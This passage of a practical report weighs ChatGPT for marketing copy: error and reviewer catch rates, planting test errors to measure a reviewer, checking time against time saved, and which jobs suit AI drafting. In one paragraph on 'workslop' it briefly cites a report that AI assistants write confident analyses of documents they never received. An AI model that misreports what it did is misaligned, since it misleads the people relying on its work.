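Both rates are assumptions. The 2% is somewhat higher than the rates OpenAI measured in tests of three of its 2025 models, but those tests did not involve marketing copy. The table shows what happens if either rate improves.

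| False claims in drafts | Share caught | False claims left, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 2.4 | 91% |
| 2% | 95% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 80% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.5% | 95% | 0.15 | 14% |

A good fact sheet might cut the number of errors in the drafts by three quarters, which would help as much as raising the catch rate from 80% to 95%. A second reviewer who also caught 80%, independently of the first, would cut the average number of missed errors from 2.4 to about 0.5. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two people tend to overlook the same plausible errors.

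False claims often survive approval by senior people or experts. Nozulela (2026) reported that South Africa's Cabinet had approved the draft AI policy before publication. Goldman (2026) described a report that NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, had accepted papers containing more than 100 invented citations. Journals let through about 85% of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues tracked. If the shop's reviewer did no better, about 10 of the 12 false claims would remain.

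That comparison is probably too harsh. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* quotes researchers who point out that checking references is not a standard part of peer review. Most of the reviewers may therefore never have checked, rather than checked and missed the error. News reports are also a biased sample, because errors that reviewers catch before publication seldom become news.

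A company can measure what share of false claims its own reviewer catches when comparing advertising copy with a fact sheet line by line, a rate that none of the evidence above provides. A colleague plants 20 false claims in a batch of drafts, keeps a list and counts how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds 16, the catch rate is 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 58% to 92%. The planted claims should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as a dropped condition or an extra benefit, because absurd claims would inflate the catch rate. The colleague then has to remove all the planted claims before publication.

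### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Poor AI-written work can waste a lot of colleagues' time. Hetzscholdt's *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* cites an estimate by the company BetterUp and Stanford researchers that "workslop", AI output that looks finished but that other people have to check and redo, costs $186 per employee per month. The figure is weak evidence because it comes second-hand from an essay that names Claude as its writer, and it doesn't subtract the time that AI saved.

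Whether ChatGPT saves time on a particular job depends mainly on how long each claim takes to check. Suppose a copywriter has 50 descriptions to write and needs 20 minutes for each, or 1,000 minutes in total. With ChatGPT, prompting and light editing take two minutes per description, or 100 minutes in total, but someone then has to check 600 claims.

| Time to check one claim | Checking | Total with ChatGPT | Compared with 1,000 minutes |
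|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 200 minutes | 300 minutes | 70% less |
| 1 minute | 600 minutes | 700 minutes | 30% less |
| 1.5 minutes | 900 minutes | 1,000 minutes | No saving |
| 5 minutes | 3,000 minutes | 3,100 minutes | About three times as long |

A reviewer can plausibly check a claim in twenty seconds when the answer is on a one-page sheet. Five minutes is more realistic when the reviewer has to find a source and read around the relevant passage, as someone would have had to do for KPMG's case studies. Human drafts need checking too, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to ChatGPT, but a copywriter who worked from the sheet knows where each claim came from and can usually note the source while writing.

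Checking time depends as much on the number of claims as on how long each one takes to check. Cutting the descriptions from 12 claims to six halves that time and may make them easier to read. Skipping the check makes ChatGPT look much faster but leaves all 12 false claims in place.

### Jobs with few facts and cheap review

ChatGPT is most useful for copy that contains little to verify. Slogans, email subject lines and invitations often have no more than one or two facts, which a reviewer can check quickly. A company can also ask for 30 slogans and check only the one it publishes, so variation among them does almost no harm. Subjective claims also carry less legal risk. The FTC pays less attention to a claim such as "ABC Cola tastes great" because consumers can judge it for themselves.

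ChatGPT is also useful for rewriting approved text, for example to shorten a description or make it less formal. The approved version serves as the fact sheet. The writer should check the new version against it for added facts and lost conditions, since "up to 8 hours" can easily become "8 hours" in a shorter version.

ChatGPT is a poor choice for drafting copy about food supplements, medicines and financial products, or comparisons with named competitors, because proof is expensive and a false claim can injure someone or lead to legal action. It is also a poor choice for reports built on case studies, because nearly every sentence is a claim about a real organisation that may read it. In both cases, a person should collect the evidence and write the claims first. ChatGPT can then suggest a headline or tidy the prose, provided that someone compares the result with the original.
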